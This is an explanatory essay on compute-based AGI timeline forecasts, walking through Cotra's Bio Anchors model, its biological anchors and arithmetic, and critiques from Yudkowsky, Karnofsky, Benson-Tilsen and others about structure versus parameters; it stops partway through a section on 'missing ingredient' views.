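# Objections to compute-based AGI timeline models that no parameter setting can express

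## How a compute-based model arrives at a date for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive, and they use different methods to date it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main methods: expert surveys, prediction markets, scenario analysis and "compute-centric" models. It defines AGI slightly differently, as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. A compute-based model dates AGI by comparing the computing power it would need with the computing power someone will be able to afford.

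Compute-based models measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most of the operations that matter for these forecasts are used in training, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (its parameters) until the network performs well. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, a one followed by 23 zeros. Because these quantities are so large, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10³⁵ is twelve orders of magnitude larger than 10²³.

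The best-known model of this kind is Bio Anchors, from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because this definition concerns effects rather than abilities, TAI could arrive without AGI, or AGI without TAI. In practice people read Bio Anchors as an AGI forecast, because Cotra uses the human brain to estimate what a transformative system would need. The model estimates something narrower than its title suggests, namely the year in which a developer could afford to train one model, many copies of which would together have that effect.

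### Why computing power

Progress in AI depends on researchers, data, algorithms and money as well as chips, so a model needs a reason to single out computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives several in its 2022 summary of Cotra's work. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them at scale. The computing power used in training had grown about ten billion times since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency, by the best available measure, had improved 44-fold since 2012. Performance also improved in a regular way as training runs grew, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws". Computing power also has a unit of measurement, unlike "ideas" and "data".

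These four reasons make computing power a reasonable basis for a forecast, but they don't prove that it determines when AGI arrives. The convenience of having a unit is a weaker reason than the other three.

### How much would be enough

Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, so Cotra could not directly measure how much compute training one requires. The human brain was the one working example of general intelligence, but the computation that "trained" it could mean the computation during one childhood or all the computation in animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared. Cotra turned these readings, and some less literal ones, into six hypotheses, called "anchors". Each gives a range of possible compute requirements, assuming developers use the methods of 2020.

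The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach full productivity, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. That was only about ten times the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Cotra raised the centre of the estimate by a factor of 1,000, partly because neural networks learn from far more data than people do. Reading GPT-3's training text at human speed would take about a hundred lifetimes.

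For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a nematode worm's (10⁴ FLOP per second). Multiplying these numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more anchors, which carry most of the weight, start from the brain's speed of operation and not from its history. Cotra estimates their training cost with a formula:

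training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra sets F at around 10¹⁶, ten times the figure for the brain, to allow for cruder design. P is the number of parameters. Cotra estimates it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, from the ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks. K and α describe how the number of training examples has to rise with the number of parameters, and Cotra takes an α of about 0.8 from earlier machine learning results.

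The remaining term, H, is the effective horizon, or roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Alexander's plain-language account, *Biological Anchors* (2022), contrasts a slot machine, which shows its result in a second, with a new company, which may take ten years. It reduces the whole formula to about H × 10³⁰ FLOP, with H in seconds. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges: one second to about 17 minutes, then up to about 12 days, then up to about 32 years. Each step up multiplies the required compute by roughly a thousand.

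The genome anchor uses the same kind of calculation but replaces the parameter count with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million, and assumes a long horizon. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She kept the anchor mostly as a rough guide to how much long-horizon training a more ordinary network might need.

The weights below are Cotra's own; the typical requirements are the rounded medians in Epoch AI's summary.

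| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain speed, feedback within minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed, genome-sized parameter count | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain speed, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
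| Neural network, long horizon | Brain speed, feedback over weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

Secondary accounts differ on these details. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) gives five anchors where Cotra has six.

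Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability they gave to low amounts of computing power. If 10²³ FLOP were enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have built it by 2020, so she ruled out anything below that figure and lowered the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's. The weighted mixture of the adjusted anchors is the model's requirement distribution, which gives the probability that each amount of computing power would be enough.

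The last row of the table, though small, is important to the disputes over Bio Anchors. It gives the probability that none of the amounts of computing power suggested by biology would be enough. Cotra thought 25 percent was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50 percent or more, because machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. If none of the amounts were enough, the framework gave her no way to estimate the requirement, so she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

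### What developers can afford

Three trends close the gap between the requirement and what anyone can buy.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, which Alexander puts at about twenty times all the money in the world. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years and to level off after falling by a factor of about a million.

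Developers also spend more on training. AlphaStar's training had cost around a million dollars. Cotra projected a billion-dollar run by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached a ceiling of 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. She based the ceiling on what governments had paid for projects such as the Manhattan Project.

The model also includes algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance as methods improve. Cotra's main evidence came from Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had dropped 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-measured task than on one that nobody has yet performed. She said she had spent less time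 on this component than on any other.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. OpenAI compares this adjustment to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a FLOP in 2019 achieved more than a FLOP in 2012.

### Where the lines cross

In a compute-based model, the computing power that the best-funded developer can buy rises over time, while the computing power that a transformative model needs falls as methods improve. The forecast is the year in which the two meet. Cotra uses a distribution of possible requirements instead of a single number, so the probability of a transformative model by a given year is the share of those requirements that the developer can meet by then.

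Cotra's forecast is a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Epoch AI lists the same forecast as 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The forecast cannot pass 90 percent this century because Cotra set aside the other 10 percent at the start.

These dates are when someone could first afford the training run. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, guesses that it would take another zero to four years to build the AI and for it to change the economy. Cotra thought her forecast was too optimistic about the near term, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays. She also thought it was too pessimistic about the far term, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. She considered 2050, a round number, a fair median for transformative AI itself.

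### The waiting time

Most of this machinery reduces to a division:

years to wait = orders of magnitude still missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose the best training runs in 2020 fell twelve orders of magnitude short of the compute required for AGI, and that effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander attributes to Cotra's forecast in a 2026 essay. The gap then shrinks each year by the base-ten logarithm of 3.6, or 0.556 orders of magnitude. Twelve divided by 0.556 is about 21.6 years, which gives a date around 2042.

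The shortcut's date is ten years before Cotra's median of 2052. The shortcut assumes a constant growth rate, but in Bio Anchors the rate changes over time. Under the model's assumptions for the years after 2025, spending doubles every two years, which adds 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. The price of compute halves every two and a half years, which adds 0.12, and algorithms improve at that same pace, adding another 0.12. The total is 0.39, or growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the same gap takes nearly 31 years to close, until about 2051. This is close to 2052 partly by luck. In the full model, spending rises a thousandfold before 2025 and its growth slows sharply once it reaches a ceiling. The constant-rate calculation ignores both changes, and the resulting errors offset each other.

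The division also shows which errors change the date most. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a requirement ten times too high delays the date by 1.8 years, and a thousandfold error, the whole distance from a medium horizon to a short one, delays it by 5.4 years. But if effective compute grows by 0.834 orders of magnitude a year (about 6.8-fold) instead of 0.556, the wait drops from 21.6 years to 14.4. Most of Cotra's report is about the requirement, but the date is quite sensitive to the growth rate, which has run well above 3.6-fold since 2020.

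### Parameters and structure

People who disagree with a forecast like this may be disputing the model's parameters or its structure. Parameters are numbers that the user of the model can change, such as the halving time of computing prices, the rate at which algorithms improve, or the weight on the evolution anchor. (They are unrelated to the parameters inside a neural network.) The structure is what the model treats as a cause and how the causes combine, so someone who doubts that computing power sets the date is disputing the structure.

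Cotra published a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own numbers, so they can easily test how disputes over parameters change the date. Alexander put more weight on the lifetime anchor and none on the genome anchor, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of Cotra's, lowered economic growth from 3 to 2 percent, and made algorithms improve faster and hardware prices fall more slowly. These changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065. Hobbhahn also kept the model, changed as few settings as he could, and got earlier dates than Cotra's. Both say exactly where they differ from her, and later data can settle much of the disagreement. Newer compute-based models, among them Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, work in much the same way, letting the user adjust investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement.

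A dispute over the model's structure is harder to enter in the spreadsheet, though it can seem as if it should fit. Alexander recounts an exchange that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a critic of Bio Anchors, imagined with Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer. Yudkowsky objects that AGI will come from a different kind of method, and he has Open Philanthropy reply that the model already has a parameter for algorithmic progress, which anyone may set higher. That reply answers the objection only if a new kind of method is equivalent to a large amount of the same kind of progress, so that the critic can express it as a number. Otherwise, raising the parameter may produce a date the critic agrees with for reasons the critic rejects. The date will then respond to the wrong evidence. For instance, it will change when chip prices change, even if the critic thinks they are irrelevant.

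Some evidence suggests that people can accept the model's inputs but not its output. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* takes predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament and feeds them into Cotra's model. The resulting dates are earlier than the forecasters' own overall timelines. The forecasters may have been inconsistent or had a more demanding definition of transformative AI, but the gap would also appear if they expected something the model leaves out to hold AI back.

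Three objections concern the model's structure. One is that comparisons with biology tell us nothing about dates, because evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. Another is that AGI requires ideas nobody has had yet, which more computing power will not supply. The third is that forecasters should start from an outside view, a forecast based on how often similar things happened in the past, and use the long record of economic growth to set an initial estimate before they turn to a model of AI in particular. The main defence partly concedes all three objections. It treats the calculation as a rough upper limit on how long AGI could take if developers found nothing better than scaling up known methods, not as a prediction of the year.

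## The view that comparisons with biology cannot date AGI

The fullest statement of this view is Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). It is a dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues with a series of forecasters, from 1988 to 2020, and he made up most of their lines. He thinks no number from biology can show when people will build AGI, whichever one a forecaster picks, and that Cotra repeated an old mistake with more careful statistics. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, answered the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021).

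### The forecasts under attack

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because scientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the nervous system. He compared it with computer-vision programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to do the same work. He then scaled this up by the number of neurons to get ten trillion operations per second (10¹³) for the whole brain. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec concluded that strong AI, an older term for AGI, would arrive around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed.

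The hardware forecast was, if anything, too cautious. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, notes that several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s. But Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, expected machines to match people within forty years, so by about 2028 rather than 2010. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay traced 2010 to a passage about when a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough, which also gives 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer. Moravec recalls predicting a $10,000 computer of that speed by about 2020 or 2030. He later raised his estimate for the brain tenfold, by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of neuron count. He still arrived at about 2030, because the price of computing had started to fall faster.

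In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computation by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy around 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he halved the estimate and left the date at 2023. This too was a date for hardware, which Kurzweil called necessary but not sufficient. He gave a later date, 2029, by which he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges take it for a person. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument, points out that he expected exponentially growing understanding of the brain to supply the software but never worked out how many years that would take.

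The third forecast is a calculation that Yudkowsky remembers from about 2006 and attributes only to "somebody on the Internet". Its author added up the computation in all the brains that preceded modern humans, got roughly 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Cotra's evolution anchor is a hundred times smaller, at 10⁴¹. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software* (2018) puts the figure closer to 10⁵⁰ if the copying of RNA and the building of proteins count as computation. The choice of what to count therefore changes the estimate by nine orders of magnitude, which moves the forecast by about 16 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

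"The trick that never works" is too strong a verdict on this record, because Moravec's 2028 and Kurzweil's 2029 were still in the future when Yudkowsky wrote, and they still are in December 2026. But AGI arriving by 2028 would not vindicate Moravec's reasoning, since it would probably come from training runs he did not foresee, on machines far larger than the one he described. His computer, running at 10¹³ operations per second, would take more than 300 years to perform the 10²³ operations that went into training GPT-3. Yudkowsky points out that nobody in 1988 had much reason to foresee such training runs, because chess programs then could play as soon as they were written, with no enormous training phase.

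### One graph out of three

Yudkowsky's first argument is that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available each year, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can graph the first, but nobody has a good measure of the second, and he writes that "we know almost nothing" about the third.

He illustrates this with a joke, Moore's Law of Mad Science, in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing today's minimum. Moravec had the same problem, because he had a graph of computing power but nothing comparable for the other two quantities.

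Bio Anchors has a term for each of the three, so the objection must be that Cotra could not know their values. The typical lifetime requirement (10²⁸ FLOP) and the evolution requirement (10⁴¹ FLOP) differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, or about 23 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. A forecast can express that much uncertainty, and Cotra's does. On its own, then, this argument supports a wide distribution of dates. To justify rejecting the distribution, Yudkowsky needs to show that the brain and evolution are the wrong places to look for the requirement.

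In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on computing power. He agreed that a forecast should use computing power, human labour and time together, but he thought computing power deserved most of the modelling effort because it had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied that constant labour does not mean constant algorithms, because the same number of researchers adds to what people know every year. Her point seems logically right to me, though it leaves open how much of past progress each input explains.

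### Twenty watts

The second argument is the essay's main one. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI will need 20 watts, or that it should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky thinks comparing operations is no better. People can see that comparing watts is absurd because they know how bodies and chips use energy. They don't know how the brain uses computation, or how the first AGI will, but he expects that if they did, the differences would look just as large.

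He notes that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can carry out a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse doesn't hold in general. Neurons are also noisy, while transistors are precise. He adds that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

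One commenter disputed that biology is wasteful, pointing out that cells copy DNA using close to the minimum energy needed. Another answered that energy efficiency is irrelevant because the question is how many operations intelligence takes. That answer is fair, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's use of the half-million figure, which is about energy too.

Karnofsky met the 20-watt comparison head on. He would take a forecast based on power seriously, he wrote, under certain conditions:

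- AI performance improved systematically as machines used more power for computing.
- Machines were just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use.
- AI was just beginning to succeed at things like vision and speech recognition, and had shown insect-like abilities at around insect-like levels of power.
- No better measure was available.

He thinks computation meets such conditions but power does not. He also sees more reason to expect people to match the brain's use of computation, which depends on software, than its use of energy, which depends on hardware.

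This reply turns a dispute about principle into one about evidence, and some of the evidence supports Karnofsky. Moravec (1998) observed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain* that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and deep learning scaling laws are a more exact version of the same observation. The comparisons with animals are much looser. Moravec rated a self-driving industrial vehicle with a billion operations per second as about equal to a guppy. Yudkowsky objects that if matching an animal's hardware were nearly enough, supercomputers would have matched the agility and vision of spiders long ago. A steady relation between computing power and performance shows only that more computing power helps. That is a good reason to base forecasts on computing power, but a weaker reason to expect AGI when computers match the human brain's computing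 power.

The evolution estimate raises a slightly different problem. In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, restated Yudkowsky's case in terms of search. He argued that evolution and human researchers take different paths through the space of possible designs, so anyone who uses the length of one path to predict the length of the other has to show that the two are connected. Karnofsky answered that he needs only the weaker claim that people will probably require no more computation than evolution used. Another commenter thought the paths were connected because deep learning researchers have borrowed from the brain.

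Karnofsky's weaker claim is plausible, but it gives a ceiling on the compute required, not a date. Even that ceiling may be too low, because evolution may have been lucky. Observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software* quotes a warning that if a simulation had to cover vast numbers of planets to produce intelligence reliably, the requirement could be many orders of magnitude higher. In the main study of this problem, which Sarma and colleagues review, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) concluded that the selection effect does not cripple the argument from evolution. Part of their evidence is that octopuses, crows and elephants separately evolved traits related to intelligence, and observers could have existed without those animals.

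### Errors that run in one direction

Yudkowsky's third argument is that when an estimate is wrong in a predictable direction, it doesn't help to keep it as the median and widen the range around it, as forecasters who distrust an estimate often do. People learn more about building AI over time and seldom forget it, so the amount of computation known to be enough for AGI falls. Someone in 1960 with an unlimited computer might have had no better plan than to rerun evolution, at 10⁴³ operations. By 2020 researchers had gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which Yudkowsky reckons had cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. A forecaster who treated 10⁴³ as equally likely to be too high or too low would have been wrong, and could have foreseen that it was too high.

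Yudkowsky has a character named Humbali argue the opposite view, insisting that anyone unsure about AGI should move towards a later and more spread-out forecast because it is humbler. Yudkowsky asks Humbali to consider a median of 50,000 years from now, with a distribution far more spread out than Cotra's. That forecast implies about a 99 percent chance that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which hardly anyone would call humble. Yudkowsky is right that no forecast is neutral simply because it is wide, and that doubt about one's own reasoning is not in itself a reason to move towards 2050.

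The claim about direction is harder to defend, and the best objection to it comes from the dialogue itself. Yudkowsky has Open Philanthropy ask what he would have told Moravec in 1988. By his logic, engineers would find methods that need less computation than biology's, so AGI should have come before 2010, which it didn't. He admits this objection has some weight, but answers that Moravec's number was too high an estimate of the least computation a mind could run on, and was still useless for timing because nobody knew how to build a mind with that much computation.

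The two halves of that answer are consistent only if the methods of 2020, scaled up far enough, would produce AGI. New knowledge reliably reduces the compute needed by a method that already works. Moravec had an estimate of the required computing speed but no working method, so the true requirement at the time could have been higher or lower than his estimate. Cotra's estimate is predictably too high only if the 2020 methods would work at sufficient scale, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would, since he expected GPT models to level off not far beyond GPT-3. He can't hold both that the estimate is sure to be too high and that the method behind it would fail. His imagined opponents tell him to choose, and he concedes that "there's some justice to that". He then separates the claim that the biological estimate reveals very little about dates from the claim that Cotra's dates are too late, which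 he bases on his own, separate picture of AI. Karnofsky's main reply, that the report sets a soft upper bound and does not pinpoint a year, assumes that the 2020 methods would work if scaled up far enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used Cotra's model, made another reply in the comments on the essay. He thought the framework could accommodate the whole argument, since a user who expects requirements to fall towards those of a single brain can move the probability there. In his own use of the model, he discarded all six anchors and entered his own distribution of requirements. Such a forecast is still compute-based, but it no longer depends on a comparison with biology, so the 20-watt argument does not apply to it. The user then needs another basis for the distribution, but Kokotajlo said that the anchors still informed his.

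### Whether one number can represent new methods

Cotra's model already assumes that better methods halve the required computing power every two to three years. Yudkowsky's fourth argument is that such a factor describes people doing the same thing more efficiently, whereas the people who build AGI will do something different. He tests the factor on the past. If methods improve at that rate and computing power can make up for older methods, he reasons, then two things should have been possible:

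- With only the methods of 2006, a program could play Go at a professional level using 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat a leading professional in 2016.
- Without the transformer, the 2017 network design on which the GPT models rest, researchers could match GPT-2 (2019) using about twice its computing power.

Yudkowsky finds neither believable, and the Go example is the more persuasive. In 2006 researchers could not successfully train networks more than a few layers deep, so they had no standard way to turn much more computing power into better results. He illustrates this with the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 models. A team today would instead train one larger model, which would not have done much better in 2007.

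Cotra answered that her factor refers to a hypothetical project in which a large team of good researchers gets an unlimited budget in a given year and has two to five years to solve the task. The requirement for that year is the computing power they would buy under their best plan. The team may invent new methods along the way, so a test limited to the methods of 2006 does not test her assumption. She thought such a team could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years early with somewhat more computing power, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more, though she was unsure of the ratios. Under this definition the backtests do not refute her factor, but nobody can observe the quantity she defined, because nobody can run that project with the researchers of 2006.

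Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested why a single factor might work even when methods change. Each algorithm benefits from more computing power within some range, beyond which returns fall steeply. New algorithms mostly extend that range. Overall progress could then look smooth, with new methods replacing old ones as those reach their limits. Kosoy asked why the relation between computing power and performance should stay the same from one method to the next. If the methods of 2020 reach their limits before AGI, then no realistic quantity of "2020 computing power" is equivalent to what AGI needs, and the model's units become meaningless.

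Data on chess programs, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano commissioned, support both sides. They compare Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern program. A team could have won in 1995 for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing if it had used modern software, and for far less than a thousandth if it had used modern hardware with the old software, so hardware contributed much more by that measure. But software contributed more to reaching the performance of 2015, because the old programs basically cannot reach it on any amount of hardware. A fixed exchange rate between software and hardware therefore works only for levels that the old method can reach. It is unknown whether existing methods could reach AGI with enough hardware.

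Karnofsky questioned how soon a new kind of method would arrive. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been among the leading candidates throughout the field's history. He suggested that methods may have changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress. He thought dramatically new approaches were a distinct possibility but saw no reason to be confident that one would dominate by 2040. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on a dramatically new approach, however. A modest change within deep learning, such as training a network in smaller specialised pieces, would also upset the calculation if it reduced the compute required much faster than the assumed halving.

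### Platt's law

The last argument is about forecasters more than AI. Yudkowsky cites a rule, which he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Cotra's report, published in 2020, gave a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky suspects that thirty years is just what sounds reasonable, and that a model with enough adjustable settings will produce that answer whatever its method.

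The source of the rule is weaker than this suggests. The rule goes back to *Technological Singularity* (1993), in which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge adds Platt's observation that believers in AI had been making such predictions for the previous thirty years. This describes how long people had been making the predictions, and it does not imply that each one looked thirty years ahead.

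The rule might still be true, and AI Impacts' collection of past forecasts allows a rough check. Matthew Barnett, a forecasting researcher, plotted them beside the line that Platt's law predicts and judged the fit good enough for a half-joking law. Karnofsky disagreed after looking at the same chart. He thought a proper trend line would be well away from Platt's, and would have predicted that Bio Anchors would give a date more than thirty years out. A commenter then fitted the line and got the result Karnofsky had described. Dropping forecasts of dates after 2100, a step the commenter called arbitrary, improved the fit and gave a median of 25 years. Another commenter put the median since 1994 at about 35 years. Forecasts do seem to cluster a few decades ahead, but the exact match with Cotra's thirty years is not much evidence of anything.

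Karnofsky also pointed out that people who used the report did not all arrive at thirty years. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had drawn medians of fifteen years or less from the same analysis. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character replies that its method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years. Checking that claim would be the right test, because under Platt's law the predicted date should move later as time passes. Yudkowsky dismisses the reply, though elsewhere in the essay he gives a reasonable basis for doubting it, which is that someone looking back can pick the trends that turned out to hold.

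The cluster would be damning only if "a few decades" had been a bad answer, and Karnofsky thinks it was a good one. He compares Moravec's forecast with the alternatives at the time, especially the common view that human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, and even by that standard he found the forecast impressive for a technology that nobody had a plan for building. If AGI comes sooner, as Yudkowsky expected, the forecast looks even better. Karnofsky accepted 2010 to 2020 as Moravec's dates, and his argument is stronger with 2028. A commenter on the essay made the more general point that nobody can show a forecasting method has failed without comparing it with another. Yudkowsky compares forecasts like Moravec's with admitting ignorance, which is hard to score against a date.

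### What Yudkowsky claims to know

Yudkowsky thought that some things about the future of AI could be predicted, but that no one could use them to date AGI. He was confident that people would eventually build AGI, because human brains prove the problem is solvable and people kept making progress on it. He was also confident that a mind as capable as a person's can run on less computation than a brain uses, and that better methods than gradient descent exist. He cited flight and nuclear weapons, which some people foresaw in general terms while others still thought they were fifty years away just two years before they arrived. He advised planning on at most two years' warning of AGI, and perhaps less.

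The same beliefs led him to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did. He thought thirty years was a long time in a field with so many researchers, who have every incentive to look for methods that need less compute than the one a forecaster knows about. Each time they find one, the compute requirement drops and the expected date moves closer. He thought that if deep learning turned out to be enough, it would probably be because AGI had arrived before about 2040, too early for anything better to replace it. He refused to name a median year, which he considered a harmful habit, but he acknowledged that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

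These are reasons to expect AGI earlier than Cotra's median, but they don't establish how much earlier. Karnofsky granted that Bio Anchors gives someone who expects AGI soon on other grounds no reason to change their mind. He argued instead that the arguments for early dates were weak and that the burden of proof lay with those making them. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how often new methods arrive, so nobody can calculate from his essay whether to expect AGI ten or twenty-five years before Cotra's median.

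Yudkowsky's other statements are more specific. Commenters on Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalled that in 2017 he had bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. One commenter read this, generously, as a median of late 2028, and guessed that Cotra's equivalent date in 2020 would have been about 2056. On those readings, Yudkowsky is closer if such an AI exists before about 2042. In the same discussion he summed up his answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", and added that if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her dates were too late.

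## The view that missing ideas, not computing power, hold AGI back

Yudkowsky expected new ideas to make AGI cheaper to build, and so to bring it sooner than Cotra forecast. Other critics agree that AGI's arrival depends on new ideas, but they think the necessary ones may be slow to come. They believe AGI needs a missing ingredient, an ability or idea that more computing power will not supply.

Some leading figures in the industry hold mild forms of this view. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. The AI risk writer Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy have argued for the view at more length, but they disagree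 about what is missing.

### Significant ideas

Benson-Tilsen set out his position in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He uses "AGI" to mean a system that changes the world the way humanity did, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to build powerful things. He thinks people will first make one by combining a set of "significant ideas" about intelligence. His examples include gradient descent, search, probability distributions and universal computation, the discovery that a single machine can run any program. Few people ever have such an idea, and many of these ideas build on earlier ones, so ten times as many researchers would not find them ten times as fast.

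This describes how AGI will come about, and it would still be true if people already had every idea they needed. Benson-Tilsen claims separately, and less firmly, that they don't. His main reason, given in a 2025 exchange with the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski titled *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, is that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that a computer doesn't contain by default, just as a pile of steel isn't already a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that researchers have all or most of these ideas. He concludes that forecasters should be fairly uncertain about the date, and he thinks an uncertain forecast should be spread over a wide range of years, which in practice makes it a late one.

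Demski objected that the same reasoning would imply that the first bridge was a long way off, even in a world full of people trying to build bridges. Benson-Tilsen agreed that their efforts make a bridge much more likely. But he answered that a forecaster needs to know what building the first bridge requires, and how much of that is still unsolved, to predict that they will finish within a few years.

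His answer is a good argument for uncertainty but a poor one for late dates. Yudkowsky criticises the same weakness in his character Humbali, who assumes that a wide forecast is automatically a humble one. Someone who has no idea how many insights are missing should give some probability to there being only one, or none. To put the median fifty years away, a forecaster needs a positive reason to think that several are missing and that each will take a long time to find.

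Benson-Tilsen's positive argument rests on how language models behave. He thinks their concepts are fixed and partial. Within some range, a model can combine its concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, but it doesn't rebuild a concept to fit a new situation as a person does. Beyond some point, which he places well within human ability, it will fail to recognise or use a new analogy. More training adds more partial concepts, but mostly ones already in the data, and it uses far more data than a person would need. He expects a model of the same design that never stopped training to have the same weakness.

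Benson-Tilsen doesn't think language models' fluent answers undermine this view. When someone talks sensibly about an abstract mathematical object, listeners can usually infer that the speaker would recognise the object in a new setting and could modify it. He thinks this inference fails for language models, because developers optimise them for tasks that are quick, easy to score and rich in examples. In his view, people should have learned from chatbots both that researchers had built something surprisingly general and that impressive conversation requires less general intelligence than anyone expected. He complains that most people drew only the first conclusion.

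### "We just need X"

Many people who grant that something is missing say it is memory, self-play, continual learning or longer time horizons, and that AGI will follow once researchers add it. Benson-Tilsen thinks this confuses a weak version of an idea with the full one.

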